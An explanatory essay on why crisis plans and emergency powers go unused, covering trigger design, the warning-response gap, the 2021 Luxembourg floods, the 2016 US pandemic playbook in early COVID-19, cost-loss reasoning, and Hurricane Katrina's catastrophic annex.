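# Why prepared crisis responses go unused: unclear triggers and political reluctance

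## Plans, powers and triggers: the basic terms

Governments, companies and aid agencies plan who should do what in a crisis, such as a flood or an epidemic. Legislatures give officials emergency powers to hold in reserve, and planners choose the warning signs that should trigger a response. When a crisis comes, officials often use these preparations late, only in part, or not at all. People who study disasters, intelligence, public health and banking have all encountered this problem, but each field uses its own terms for it.

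A *plan* is a written account of who should do what in a given kind of crisis. A *standing power* is a legal authority that an official may use without new legislation, such as the US president's power under the Defense Production Act to require companies to put government orders first. A plan and a power can exist separately. A town may have a flood plan but no legal right to make people leave their homes, and a president may hold a sweeping power that nobody has planned how to use. *Activation* is the official step that puts a plan or power into use, though lawyers usually speak of invoking a legal power. A *trigger* is a condition, set in advance, that should start an action or at least a decision when it is met.

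### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a small town on a river has a flood plan whose trigger has five parts. The *indicator*, the quantity or event that somebody watches, is the height of the water at the old bridge. The *threshold*, the level at which the condition is met, is three metres. The mayor decides whether to activate the plan, on the advice of a duty engineer. The action is to put up barriers, close the riverside road and open the school as a shelter. The fifth part is a rule for ending the measures, which the mayor lifts once the river has stayed below two and a half metres for twelve hours. Without this rule, a mayor who activates the plan makes a commitment of unknown length, which is another reason to hesitate.

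A gauge at the bridge measures water that has already arrived. If the low streets flood at 2.8 metres, the gauge is a *lagging indicator*, meaning that it moves only after much of the damage is done. A rainfall forecast would give the town more time to act but would be wrong more often.

Planners also choose how much to leave to the mayor's judgment. An *automatic trigger* starts the action without a further decision. With *discretion*, an official judges at the time whether to act. *Guided discretion* lies between the two, with a published rule that suggests an action but lets officials depart from it. The Institute of Medicine's *Indicators and Triggers* (2013), a planning guide for American hospitals and emergency services, draws a similar line between "scripted" and "non-scripted" triggers. A hospital might activate its mass-casualty plan, without analysis, whenever an incident involves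 more than 20 victims. Declaring an influenza pandemic takes days of interpretation by experts. The guide bases the choice on the quality of the data. A single case of anthrax suits a scripted trigger, while a cluster of diarrhoeal illness needs investigation first. A scripted response is fast, but it can commit too many or too few resources to the incident.

Planners still need to write down procedures for triggers that leave room for judgement. For these non-scripted triggers, the Institute of Medicine wants them to settle beforehand who receives the information, who analyses it and who decides. It also observes that data become less certain in larger jurisdictions because totals hide local shortages, which is especially relevant to national governments. A state may have plenty of free hospital beds in total while one of its cities has none.

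Aid agencies use both automatic triggers and expert judgement. The IFRC (2022), the international Red Cross federation, sets out a routine in which a national society chooses its triggers and early actions, writes and validates a plan, arranges the money, and then monitors the situation until it reaches the threshold. PreventionWeb's *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action* describes Red Cross protocols under which ring-fenced money becomes available at that moment. But the federation also accepts expert judgement as an alternative to automatic triggers, according to the Climate Centre's *IFRC issues new operational framework for anticipatory action*.

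### From signal to delivery

A response has five stages. The first is a signal, a change in the world that points to a threat. Someone then turns the signal into a warning and gets it to a person who can act, and that person makes a decision. Activation makes the decision official, and delivery puts the barriers, money or medicine where people need them.

The town's response can stop at any of these points. There may be no signal because debris jams the gauge, or because the rain falls on a tributary that joins the river below the bridge. The gauge may read 2.9 metres and rising, but the engineer, who has instructions to call at three, goes home without giving a warning. If the engineer does call, but the summer fair is the next day, the mayor may ask for one more reading. If the mayor agrees at once, he or she may then find that closing the road requires a signature from the county, whose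 office opens at nine. Even with every signature in place, the barriers may be out of reach in a depot on the far side of the flooded road.

All five versions end with flooded houses and an unused plan, but their remedies have little in common. A better gauge will not help if the mayor waits, nor will a braver mayor if the barriers are out of reach. Each step also takes time, and past a certain point a correct warning reaches the right person too late to be of much use.

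In July 2021, Luxembourg had its costliest flood on record, which put more than 6,500 homes under water and caused over €145 million in damage. Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues (2026), in *Signals without action*, reconstructed the sequence of events from public records and archived forecasts. By 11 July, three days before the worst of the rain, an index of how far a set of forecasts departs from the normal range had reached the level that forecasters treat as a very strong sign of extreme rainfall. Luxembourg's weather service and water agency had access to forecasts of this kind.

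Their rules did not take those forecasts into account. The threshold for a red weather alert was 80 millimetres of rain in 24 hours, or 45 in six, at a single station at Findel airport. The forecast for Findel stayed below it. On 14 July the station measured 74.2 millimetres in twelve hours, a daily record since observations began in 1947, and the weather service still issued no red alert. A station about twelve kilometres away recorded 105.8 millimetres in 24 hours, but the plan did not use its readings. The water agency, which relied on measured river levels, issued a red flood alert at 17:20 UTC, when several rivers were already flooding.

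Even a red alert did not automatically activate the national Crisis Unit. The crisis-coordination office first had to evaluate the situation, and then the Prime Minister had to decide. The unit first met at midnight, more than six hours after the alert according to Da Costa and colleagues. The government's phone app also failed, sending residents nothing that day because a security certificate had expired. The fire and rescue service had texted local officials in the afternoon, but its message did not contain the word "alert".

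Da Costa and colleagues put most of the blame on the thresholds and on the division of responsibility between agencies. In the University of Reading's *Why do disasters still happen, despite early warnings?* (2026), Da Costa acknowledges that thresholds coordinate a response, make clear who is in command and prevent needless disruption, but argues that they also build in a wait for certainty when forecasts offer only probabilities. That seems right but incomplete. The Prime Minister convened the Crisis Unit under the severe-weather plan while the weather alert was still orange, and the government's own review justified this by a clause on flash floods. The rules therefore did not always require a red alert before action, and documents alone can hardly settle how much of the delay came from the rules and how much from the people applying them.

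An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself either. Neighbouring countries, which drew on wider networks of stations and the full range of forecasts, issued red-level alerts on 13 July. More than 180 people still died in Germany, and over a third of the residents later surveyed there said they had received no alert.

### What an unused plan is not

Observers often mistake other failures for an unused plan. The simplest of these is having no plan at all. If a city had no written plan for a flood, its mayor failed to prepare, and even a well-worded trigger would not have helped.

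A plan may also have decayed. The document exists, but the people who knew it have left, the stocks have expired, or the phone numbers no longer reach anyone, so activating it would have produced little. From outside, this looks just like reluctance because nothing arrives in either case. An inquiry has to check whether the plan was still usable before it blames officials for not activating it.

Officials are sometimes right to set a plan aside, because a plan for the wrong kind of crisis can do harm if people follow it faithfully. British preparations before COVID-19 suffered from both decay and bad fit. For *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?*, Joi (2026) interviewed Nikki Ikani, who studies warnings at Leiden University and King's College London. Ikani recalled that reports on two British pandemic exercises in 2016, Alice and Cygnus, had criticised both an over-reliance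 on outdated influenza plans and an erosion of knowledge about preparedness. Planners continued to assume that a pandemic would resemble flu. An official who hesitated to follow a flu plan against a coronavirus may have had good reason, and calling that plan "unused" would overlook the earlier mistake of planning for the wrong disease.

A rough test to separate these cases is whether the plan would have helped if officials had activated it when the warning came, with the staff and stocks they had that day. The failure lies in not using the plan only if it would have helped.

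### The warning-response gap

Researchers on conflict and intelligence use the term *warning-response gap* for the failure to act on a warning that was received and correct. The term dates back at least to the 1990s, when it was used in work on why governments did so little about wars and atrocities that analysts had foreseen. Earlier research on surprise attacks, starting with Pearl Harbor, looked mainly at why analysts missed or misread the signs.

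*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that much of the research on warning sorts outcomes too crudely into successes and failures. Ikani thinks the idea of a warning-response gap improves on this by treating warning as a process, but still does not define successful and failed warnings well enough. Ikani scores a warning separately on analysis (was it accurate and timely?), process (did it reach the right people?) and politics (did they take it seriously?), each on a scale from complete failure to full success. A warning can score well on one and badly on another, and raising one score may lower another. For example, an analyst who simplifies a finding to win a minister's attention may get a hearing but make the warning less accurate.

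Under this scheme, the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine counts as a success, because it was detailed and correct and the Biden administration accepted it. A former US intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, treats the same episode as a prime example of failure, because the heaviest sanctions and most of the lethal aid came only after Russian troops had crossed the border. Ikani and the former officer hardly disagree about the facts, but they apply different standards. For Ikani, a warning succeeds when decision-makers understand it in time and consider what to do, even if they then dismiss it on its merits. The former officer wants preventive action. This difference makes the gap harder to measure than it sounds, because a leader who weighs a correct warning and decides that the drawbacks of acting are too great has left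 a gap by the officer's standard but not by Ikani's. Israeli leaders before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 were in roughly this position. They had warning, but feared that mobilising would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

Explanations of the gap focus on different steps between warning and response. The former officer stresses the decision: the harm from acting on a warning that comes to nothing falls visibly on one person, while the harm from waiting spreads across a whole system (an incentive behind what economists call inaction bias). The officer adds that leaders get little training in turning a probability into a choice, and that often no office is responsible for getting from a warning to a decision. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, mentions unclear triggers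 and ambiguous mandates, but also a problem that political courage would not solve: in many places where the data suggest that conflict is about to break out, nobody has the people or equipment to respond quickly.

### Selection and hindsight

Nearly everything known about unused plans comes from cases that ended badly, because disasters lead to inquiries that produce documents. Ikani notes that research on warning has concentrated on single cases of failure, while successes are less visible and often stay classified. When officials act on a warning and prevent the threat, outsiders may mistake their success for a *false alarm*, which is a response to a threat that does not materialise. The opposite error, a *missed alarm*, is a late response, or none, to a threat that does materialise, and it leaves far more evidence.

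Plans that officials were right not to use leave the fewest records. In 2011 the storm system that devastated Joplin, Missouri, also sent a tornado through a neighbourhood of Minneapolis. Hospitals and ambulance services in Joplin activated their disaster plans at once. Those in Minneapolis did not, because early reports indicated mostly minor injuries that ordinary services could handle. The Institute of Medicine cites the Minneapolis decision as a contrast with Joplin. Without Joplin, few people outside Minneapolis would have had a reason to record it.

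A simple calculation shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the river in the invented town passes three metres twenty times in thirty years and floods the town on two of those occasions. The mayor waits every time. After each flood, an inquiry finds that the river had passed the threshold, the engineer had called, and nobody acted. Yet the chance of a flood on any given call was only one in ten, and the mayor was right to wait eighteen times out of twenty. Acting on every call would mean paying for twenty responses to prevent the damage of two floods, so it makes sense only if responding to a flood averts damage worth more than ten times the cost of a response. That is quite likely for putting up barriers and closing a road, but it may not be for evacuating the whole town.

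Judging Luxembourg's response also requires knowing how often the forecast index reached its top band over the country and no flood followed, but that number is missing. Hindsight can also make a disaster seem less predictable than it was. Luxembourg's Prime Minister said afterwards that nobody could have predicted the extent of the flooding, which was true of the exact damage but much less true of the rain. Even when disasters occur, the evidence depends on who chose to investigate. Two German state parliaments held inquiries into the 2021 floods, and the Dutch Court of Audit examined the response in the Netherlands, but Luxembourg carried out only an internal review.

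A single disaster can show how a response stopped, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. For example, the history of the pandemic playbook that White House staff wrote in 2016 can show which step failed, if the reader starts from what officials knew in January and February 2020 rather than what everyone knew by April. The scale of the disaster does not prove that the playbook would have prevented it. Bank supervision and disaster insurance are better sources for estimating how often responses stop, because a regulator or insurer applies one rule to many banks or storms and the count includes uneventful years.

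## The 2016 pandemic playbook and the first weeks of COVID-19

In 2016 the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy for the US president, wrote a guide to handling the next dangerous epidemic. Diamond and Toosi reported in *Trump team failed to follow NSC's pandemic playbook* (2020) that the civil servants and political appointees behind the guide wanted to improve on world leaders' fumbled first response to the Ebola outbreak of 2014–15. Their outlet, Politico, published the 69-page document in March 2020, when American hospitals were already running short of masks.

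### How the playbook works

The National Security Council's *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* (2016) divides an outbreak into phases, each with its own trigger. When events meet a trigger, officials work through a list of questions, each assigned to particular agencies, and then a list of decisions, each assigned to a level of government, from working groups up to the president. The playbook has separate lists for outbreaks abroad and outbreaks inside the United States.

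In the domestic "credible threat" phase, for example, the health department has to find out how fast the disease is spreading and whether diagnostic testing is keeping up. Committees then consider whether to declare a public health emergency, restrict travel, find money for the response and speed up work on drugs and vaccines.

The 2016 pandemic playbook covered diseases like COVID-19. It listed "SARS and other novel corona viruses" among the pathogens that should cause heightened concern, and put coronaviruses in the same top tier as new strains of influenza. It also assumed that officials would have to choose "with incomplete information", because early in an outbreak more is unknown than known.

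The table sets the domestic triggers beside the approximate dates on which events in 2020 met them.

| Phase | Trigger in the playbook | Met in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, elevated threat | "Identification of a human case of a pathogen of pandemic potential (PPP) anywhere" | By 15 January, when US government scientists were already developing a test |
| 1C, credible threat | "Confirmation of multiple human cases of a PPP anywhere", or a finding of significant potential for a public health emergency | By 21 January, the date of the first confirmed US case |
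| 2A | "efficient and sustained human-to-human transmission of a novel virus anywhere", and/or declaration of a public health emergency | 31 January at the latest |
| 2B | "Increasing number of cases in U.S.", or a burden on health care beyond a state's resources, and/or a state or local request for help | March, when states were asking for stockpiled supplies |
| 2C | Cases still climbing, with long-term disruption of services, and/or a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act, the disaster-relief law | 13 March |

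The first of these triggers is extremely sensitive. The list of worrying pathogens also includes the flaviviruses, and one of them, dengue, infects people every day. If the trigger were applied literally, the elevated phase would never end. The playbook makes an exception for one strain of influenza that people occasionally catch from pigs, because it poses a similar problem. A trigger that is met so often can justify a meeting, but it can hardly justify a large purchase of masks.

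### January to March 2020

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, learned of the new disease from a public report on 30 December 2019. That date and most of those below come from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022), for which the Democratic majority staff held more than 90 interviews and briefings. The committee's report harshly criticizes a Republican administration, but its chronology is based on documents and testimony.

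*Is COVID-19 the end of US hegemony?* dates the first reports to reach the White House to 3 January. On 15 January a CDC scientist told state and local officials on a conference call that the threat was remote. He said they might not need the test his team was developing unless the outbreak grew much larger than expected, according to an email summarising the call that was reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). Late in the month Chinese scientists told the deputy national security adviser that the virus was spreading out of control and that roughly half the cases involved spread without symptoms. They advised the Americans to think of the 1918 influenza pandemic rather than the 2003 SARS outbreak. The president heard about these warnings at once.

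On 31 January, ten days after the first confirmed US case, Health Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency and the administration restricted travel from China. The playbook lists both steps. If anything, the travel limits were bolder than the playbook's guidance, which warns that border screening is legally complex and can harm trade and the response itself.

Most other steps on the lists came late. The CDC's first test kits reached laboratories around 8 February and proved faulty, which delayed testing by at least three weeks. Until 27 February the agency generally limited testing to people who had travelled to China or met a confirmed patient, although data from early February showed that most cases outside China involved no travel to the mainland. By 29 February it had tested fewer than 1,200 people, when tens of thousands of Americans were probably infected. The White House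 brought in commercial laboratories only in early March, and by April they were doing more than 80 per cent of the country's testing.

Protective equipment was even scarcer. In January the national stockpile held 12.5 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks health workers need, and many had expired. The CDC had earlier estimated that a pandemic would require at least 1.7 billion, so the stockpile covered less than one per cent of the need. In early February the State Department nevertheless shipped 17.8 tons of donated equipment to China on the flights it was using to bring Americans home. In mid-February the health department found "no known immediate problems with medical supply chains", although a week earlier another federal report had recorded that 96 per cent of pharmacy owners and managers were short of surgical masks. *United States response to the COVID-19 pandemic, January–November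 2020* records that the government began to use its procurement powers under the Defense Production Act only in mid-March. It signed its first large contracts for protective equipment on 21 March, and deliveries began in May.

The administration was also slow to request money, although the health department's emergency funds were nearly empty. Azar told the Senate committee that he had warned the White House budget office in early February that the response would need substantial extra funding. The administration asked Congress for this funding on 24 February.

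On 4 March the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2020) wrote in a fact sheet that it was not preparing an emergency declaration beyond the one already in force. The president declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act nine days later. Events had certainly met the trigger for phase 2A by 31 January. From that date, the government took 24 days to ask for money, 42 to declare the nationwide emergency, 45 to issue its first nationwide measures against the spread of the virus and 50 to order protective equipment on a large scale.

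The steps officials took promptly needed few signatures and no new money. The late steps required them to persuade budget staff, manufacturers or laboratories, or to admit publicly that the virus was already spreading in the country.

### Staff changes and the playbook's fate

One explanation is that the playbook was lost in the handover between administrations, although the outgoing Obama White House tried to pass on its planning. In January 2017 it took 30 incoming Trump staff through an exercise that included a pandemic, as Brookings recounts. The new administration was also briefed on the playbook that year, and Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, was enthusiastic about it. In 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, removed Bossert and disbanded the directorate that kept the playbook, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*.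 The administration never fully adopted the playbook as its strategy.

Officials disputed parts of this account. In Good Morning America's *'They didn't run the plays'*, a senior official said that another office had absorbed the directorate's work without losing any pandemic posts, and that staff had consulted the playbooks, but gave no example when asked for one idea they had taken from them. The critics cannot prove neglect, though. Ron Klain, who had coordinated Obama's Ebola response, admitted that he did not know whether Trump's staff had failed to read the playbook or had read it and ignored it. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that a plan is more likely to go unused when the people who know it leave.

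### The plan that was supposed to replace it

A National Security Council official gave a different defence, quoted in Axios' *Road not taken*, saying that the playbook was "quite dated" and that newer policies had superseded it. There was a newer plan, the Pandemic Crisis Action Plan (PanCAP), which FEMA and the health department had written in 2013 and revised in January 2018. They designed it mainly for influenza, and it had what FEMA's fact sheet called "defined triggers for movement between threat phases".

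The defence is weak because PanCAP did not tell officials to wait. The playbook's domestic section was based partly on PanCAP, and the two plans had nearly the same triggers. Draft slides from the health department, HHS's *COVID-19 (2019-nCoV)* (2020), dated 12 February, list the PanCAP triggers for phase 2A, which include efficient and sustained human-to-human transmission and the declaration of a public health emergency. The slides place the country in phase 1C, although Azar had declared such an emergency twelve days earlier.

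Twelve days into the emergency, the officials who prepared the department's draft slides were working on new triggers. Under one proposal, the country would enter phase 2A when the virus had passed through three generations of infection (one person infects a second, who infects a third, and so on) in several separate parts of the United States. The number of generations was still marked "For Discussion". Another proposal required infections with no known source in more than three places at once. A flow chart at the end of the slides contradicts the first proposal by requiring third-generation spread in a country other than the United States.

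Rewriting the triggers had some merit. A plan that moves to the next phase because the government has declared an emergency is partly circular, and it penalises an official who declares early. Few Americans were known to be infected at that point. But the proposed domestic triggers had a worse fault, because they depended on tests that the government was not running. Laboratories can find infections with no link to travel only by testing people with no link to travel, and the CDC's criteria mostly excluded those people for another two weeks. The triggers for closing schools and cancelling gatherings were worse still. One version required evidence that local health services could no longer contain the disease while providing good care, which would appear only after the disease had spread.

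The slides also list the main federal decisions in the 2018 plan. The emergency declaration and the border measures are marked differently from the rest, apparently with a tick. The unticked decisions cover supplementary funding, the stockpile, supply shortages and the Defense Production Act. Under either plan, then, officials in February had taken the same two steps and left the same others undone. Knauer, a legal scholar, likewise notes that the Trump administration was slow to carry out any of the federal plans, even though it had revised them as recently as 2017 and 2018.

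The replacement also did not last long once the government had adapted it. HHS's *PanCAP adapted U.S. government COVID-19 response plan* (2020), dated 13 March, named the health department as the lead agency. Five days later the president told FEMA to take over. According to Horn and Lindsay, in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, this was the first known case of the agency leading the response to a public health incident. FEMA found in its own review that none of the existing plans had accounted for this, and that the gap had made the response harder to coordinate.

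### Triggers for a discussion

A third explanation is the playbook's design. Its triggers start deliberation, after which officials decide what to do at their discretion. At the credible-threat stage, they are to consider declaring a public health emergency. If they decide against it, they are to "identify the triggers and thresholds for activating" one. The playbook repeats this instruction, as a question, for a disaster declaration. If officials find that supplies of protective equipment are sufficient, they are to ask what would signal that supplies are running out. The National Security Council thus left some of the most important thresholds for people to work out during the crisis.

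The playbook did not set numerical triggers because nobody in 2016 could say how many cases of an unknown disease should close schools. It said the criteria would need constant reassessment as facts about the pathogen came in. This reason is less convincing for supplies. For almost any respiratory disease, planners could have defined in advance a measure of how many weeks the country's respirators would last at the rate hospitals use them in an epidemic, and the level at which the government starts buying more.

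An official could have followed every page of the playbook and held each meeting on time without ordering anything. Luciana Borio, the Council's former director for medical and biodefense preparedness, told the Senate committee that the playbook was a simple roadmap that was not very helpful to public health experts and could not make up for a lack of expertise and leadership.

### Psychological, organisational and political explanations

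The playbook's fate is only part of the larger question of why the government responded slowly despite so much warning. Parker and Stern (2022), in *The Trump Administration and the COVID-19 crisis*, examine the slow response using three kinds of explanation that researchers had developed for surprise attacks and other policy failures. Roughly, psychological explanations concern how leaders perceive a threat, organisational explanations concern how agencies work and share information, and political explanations concern how a threat competes with everything else on a leader's agenda. Other research and the official record offer some evidence for each.

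Many people underestimated the virus. President Trump said on 22 January that the government had it "totally under control", and the Department of Homeland Security rated the immediate risk as low until 28 February. The health department's slides of 12 February still showed small, SARS-like clusters as a possible outcome, alongside a flu-like pandemic. But the information for a better judgement was available. On 9 February a senior health official at the Department of Veterans Affairs used public data to warn colleagues that the United States was only a couple of weeks behind China. The two groups drew very different conclusions from similar figures, which suggests that perception mattered.

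The president's own behaviour is harder to explain. *Leaders’ Windows of Tolerance for Affect Arousal* argues that he had little capacity to regulate his reactions under stress, and that his first impeachment trial, which overlapped with the start of the pandemic, had probably reduced it further. The authors concede that a deliberate strategy of claiming credit and avoiding blame would have looked very similar. If so, his behaviour provides little evidence for one explanation over the other.

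The evidence for organisational problems is firmer. Federal law gives overlapping roles to the health and homeland security departments, and even inside the health department officials were unsure whether the CDC or the office of the assistant secretary for preparedness was in charge. On 2 March that assistant secretary learned from a news report that he was to lead the department's response. The overall lead passed from the health secretary to the vice-president and then to FEMA within two months. *Trumping the Centers for Disease Control* (Schiff and Mallinson, 2023) compared the CDC's response with its earlier successes against H1N1 influenza and Ebola, and found that both political interference and internal problems had hampered the agency. The failure of the test kit was mainly an internal problem. CDC officials still disagree about its exact cause, but internal reviews found inadequate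 laboratory controls, which a more attentive president probably could not have fixed.

The best evidence for the political explanation concerns money and public messages. The political scientist Kenneth Roberts argues that the administration played down the emergency because it was preoccupied with the economic effects and the possible political fallout. After a CDC official warned on 25 February that the virus would disrupt everyday life, the White House began requiring the agency to get its approval for briefings and guidance. Anne Schuchat, who later led the CDC's response, described an "avoid bad news bias" among senior officials. Warnings had already reached the White House. Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, wrote in late January that the virus could put millions of Americans at risk and cost trillions of dollars. KFF Health News, summarising a New York Times report, calls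 this the highest-level alert known to have circulated in the West Wing at the time.

Parker and Stern conclude that presidential leadership is a factor in all three explanations and that the president was ultimately responsible for ensuring a sound decision process. Erik Dahl similarly argues in *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2023) that good intelligence helps only when political leaders are receptive to it and ready to act. The president does seem to have been ultimately responsible, but it is less certain that his leadership explains the failures, since different steps failed for different reasons. Testing failed largely inside the agencies, whereas the public message changed after the White House took control of it.

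### What following the playbook would have changed

Klain thinks that following the playbook "would have made a big difference". The journalist James Fallows goes further in an article in Government Executive (2020), arguing that a system was in place to contain the disaster and that the people in charge could not be bothered to use it. Others doubt that the system was adequate. A federal exercise in 2019, Crimson Contagion, had simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China, and Think Global Health cites the results as proof of a twenty-year failure of preparedness. Claremont Review of Books repeats the legal scholar Christopher DeMuth's complaint that critics compare the real government with an all-competent one that never faces uncertainty.

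Ordering respirators at the end of January would have eased the shortage in its first weeks but not ended it. Deliveries began about six weeks after the government signed its contracts. With the same lag, contracts signed on 31 January would have produced their first respirators in mid-March, just as hospitals were running out. But the deliveries made in May came to less than two per cent of the 598 million respirators on order, or under 12 million, about what the stockpile had held in January. An early order might have done more if officials had also accepted an American manufacturer's repeated offers, made from January to March, to increase production, because fewer buyers were competing for the same materials in January.

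Acting earlier on testing would have helped more. Officials who answered the playbook's question about diagnostic capacity honestly in mid-February would have said no. Commercial laboratories expanded quickly in March and April, and the government could have asked them to do so two or three weeks sooner without new technology or a stockpile. An earlier request to Congress would have helped with both tests and equipment, and Azar had already argued for one within the government.

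The playbook would have helped least with the decisions that most affected how fast the virus spread. An appendix lists school dismissals, telework and cancelled gatherings as measures officials might consider, but it gives no trigger, such as a date or case count, for starting them. Researchers have since estimated how many lives an earlier start would have saved.

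## Ambiguous signals and ambiguous wording

Two officials who disagree about whether events have met a trigger may be disagreeing about the facts or about the words. In the invented river town, debris on the gauge might leave the engineer unsure whether the water stands at 2.8 metres or 3.2, and a second gauge would help. If the plan said "dangerously high water" instead of three metres, the engineer and the mayor could agree on the exact height and still disagree about closing the road, and a second gauge would not settle it.

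The way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether both officials would agree if they had a complete and accurate account of events. If so, they lacked evidence; otherwise, the wording is vague. Many triggers have both problems. For example, the 2016 pandemic playbook includes a trigger for health care burdens that exceed a state's resources. Applying it depends on hospital data that arrive late and on someone's judgment of when resources have run out.

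Better measurement, such as better river gauges or better tests of what an AI model can do, is the natural remedy for poor evidence. Vague wording needs a definition, or a named person whose interpretation is final. Planners can also make a trigger too precise. Luxembourg's threshold of 80 millimetres of rain at Findel airport was unambiguous, but it did not account for the heavier rain twelve kilometres away.

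### Acting on an uncertain signal

Officials usually have to decide before the evidence is complete. Responsible Statecraft's *How crisis warning works*, an essay from the early months of COVID-19, points out that people who give warnings can usually describe risks but not certainties. A slight shift in a hurricane's path can make a costly evacuation unnecessary. Officials therefore have to judge how likely a threat must be before a response is worth its cost.

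Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the threat is real, and that it averts a loss L if the threat is real. Let p be the probability that it is. An official who does nothing can expect to lose p × L that a response would have saved. An official who acts pays C for certain. Acting is therefore better when C is less than p × L, or, dividing both sides by L, when

p > C/L.

Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. If, for example, C is 1 and L is 20, in any unit of money or harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so the official should act on a threat that is 95% likely not to happen. L is the loss that the response averts, which may be much less than the total damage. If the response could prevent only half of the 20, the threshold would double to 10%.

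The next step is to work out p from a signal, using Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers here are again illustrative. Suppose that 2% of suspicious events turn out to be real threats, and that a certain signal appears in 80% of the real threats and 10% of the harmless events. Among 1,000 events, the counts would be:

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
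|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No signal | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The signal appears 114 times, and 16 of those events are real threats, so it raises p from 2% to about 14%. The official was right to wait while p was below the 5% threshold but should act once the signal appears, although about six alarms in seven will be false. Responding to all 114 signals costs 114 and averts losses of 320. Responding to the 886 events without a signal would be wasteful, since fewer than one in 200 is a real threat. An official who follows the rule perfectly will therefore still miss four real threats.

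A long list of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is badly set. In this example, a reviewer who saw 98 unnecessary responses might well raise the threshold, which would make things worse. The calculation leaves out the harm false alarms do to the officials who raise them, which can make C much larger for the person deciding than for the public.

Careful officials who apply this rule to the same signal can still reach opposite conclusions. If one official thinks that only 0.5% of such events are real threats, the signal raises p to just under 4%, and that official should wait, while a colleague who starts from 2% should act. Noise can also change the decision. Ikani notes that signs of upheaval are often weak or hard to pick out from large amounts of irrelevant information. If the signal appeared in 40% of harmless events instead of 10%, the colleague's p would also be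 only about 4%, and both officials should wait.

Officials can also wait for more information. Suppose that a week's wait would show for certain whether the threat is real. Acting at once has an expected gain of about 1.8 (a 14% chance of averting a loss of 20, minus the response's cost of 1). An official who waits pays for a response only if the threat is real, but the late response averts less of the loss. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the late response would still avert at least about 14 of the original 20. That may be true of a slow drought, but it is unlikely for an epidemic whose cases double every few days. Waiting can therefore be a bad decision even when it would show for certain whether the threat is real.

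Finally, the threshold depends on the action. If closing schools costs 4 and averts the same loss of 20, it is justified only when p is at least 20%, so a signal that raises p to 14% is not enough. The same signal easily justifies a step that costs 1, such as asking laboratories to prepare tests. A single trigger for both steps will either close schools too early or alert laboratories too late.

### Hurricane Katrina and the catastrophic annex

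After a disaster in the United States, the federal government normally waits for states to request help before sending it, which emergency managers call a "pull" system. This works badly when the disaster overwhelms the officials who must make the requests. The National Response Plan, the federal government's general disaster plan in 2005, therefore had a Catastrophic Incident Annex for a "push" system, in which federal agencies send help without waiting for requests. The annex covered medical teams, search and rescue, shelters, food and water, according to Government Executive's *DHS failed to use catastrophe response plan in Katrina's wake* (2005).

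Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, was responsible for deciding whether to invoke the annex. Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. On 30 August Chertoff declared an "incident of national significance", which allowed him to coordinate the federal response, but he never invoked the annex.

He had ample warning. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a House select committee, found that 56 hours before landfall the storm was already extremely likely to flood three-quarters of New Orleans. Two days before landfall, the National Weather Service predicted that a category 4 or 5 hurricane would hit the city, whose levees could withstand roughly a category 3. Federal, state and local officials had rehearsed such a storm in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, which predicted 60,000 deaths. By the cost-loss rule, the case for sending buses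 and boats before the storm was overwhelming.

The Department of Homeland Security later explained that it thought the annex applied only to disasters that come with no notice or short notice. Katrina had been forecast for days. The House committee replied that the annex says only that a catastrophic incident *may* occur with little or no warning. On that reading, the annex could still apply to a storm that had been forecast.

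The department's reading has some logic, but the rest of the annex supports the committee's. With several days' notice, agencies can move supplies close to the danger and ask states what they need. The department had done some of this, and Louisiana even said it was satisfied with the supplies in place. But the annex also lists large numbers of casualties and displaced people, damage to infrastructure, mass evacuation, and a lack of reliable information for 24 to 48 hours or longer, all of which can follow a storm that everybody expected. Supplies stored outside the flooded area also still need an order to move.

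It is harder to show that the wording caused the delay. The department gave its reading months after the storm, in a letter replying to criticism from government auditors, so the letter is poor evidence of what Chertoff thought in August. Other failures point to a lack of attention. Chertoff made only general enquiries about preparations before landfall and accepted the reassurances he got. He also waited until about 36 hours after landfall to convene the group of senior officials who were supposed to plan several days ahead. No dispute over the word "may" prevented him from convening it earlier, and the White House had been pressing his department to do so before the storm.

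The federal government did not need the annex to send help before a state asked, because the Stafford Act already allowed it. After Hurricane Iniki in 1992, FEMA had sent supplies to the Hawaiian island of Kauai before local officials requested them. The annex was mainly an instruction to federal staff to stop waiting for requests. Without it, only some staff took the initiative. FEMA officials flew food and water to stranded people and hired more than 100 ambulances that Louisiana had not requested. At other times they did not act on requests that state and local officials made in conference calls, assuming written versions would follow.

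Poor evidence caused a separate delay once the storm had passed. On Monday morning, emergency staff in New Orleans heard that a levee had broken at the 17th Street Canal. Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA official, saw the break from a helicopter that evening and telephoned the head of the agency at about seven. A written account reached the White House just after midnight, but officials did not consider the break confirmed until about 6:30 on Tuesday morning. They had only one observer's account, an earlier army engineers' report had not confirmed the break, and from the air a broken levee can be hard to tell from one that water is flowing over. The distinction matters because a broken levee keeps letting water in after the storm surge has fallen and water has stopped flowing over intact ones.

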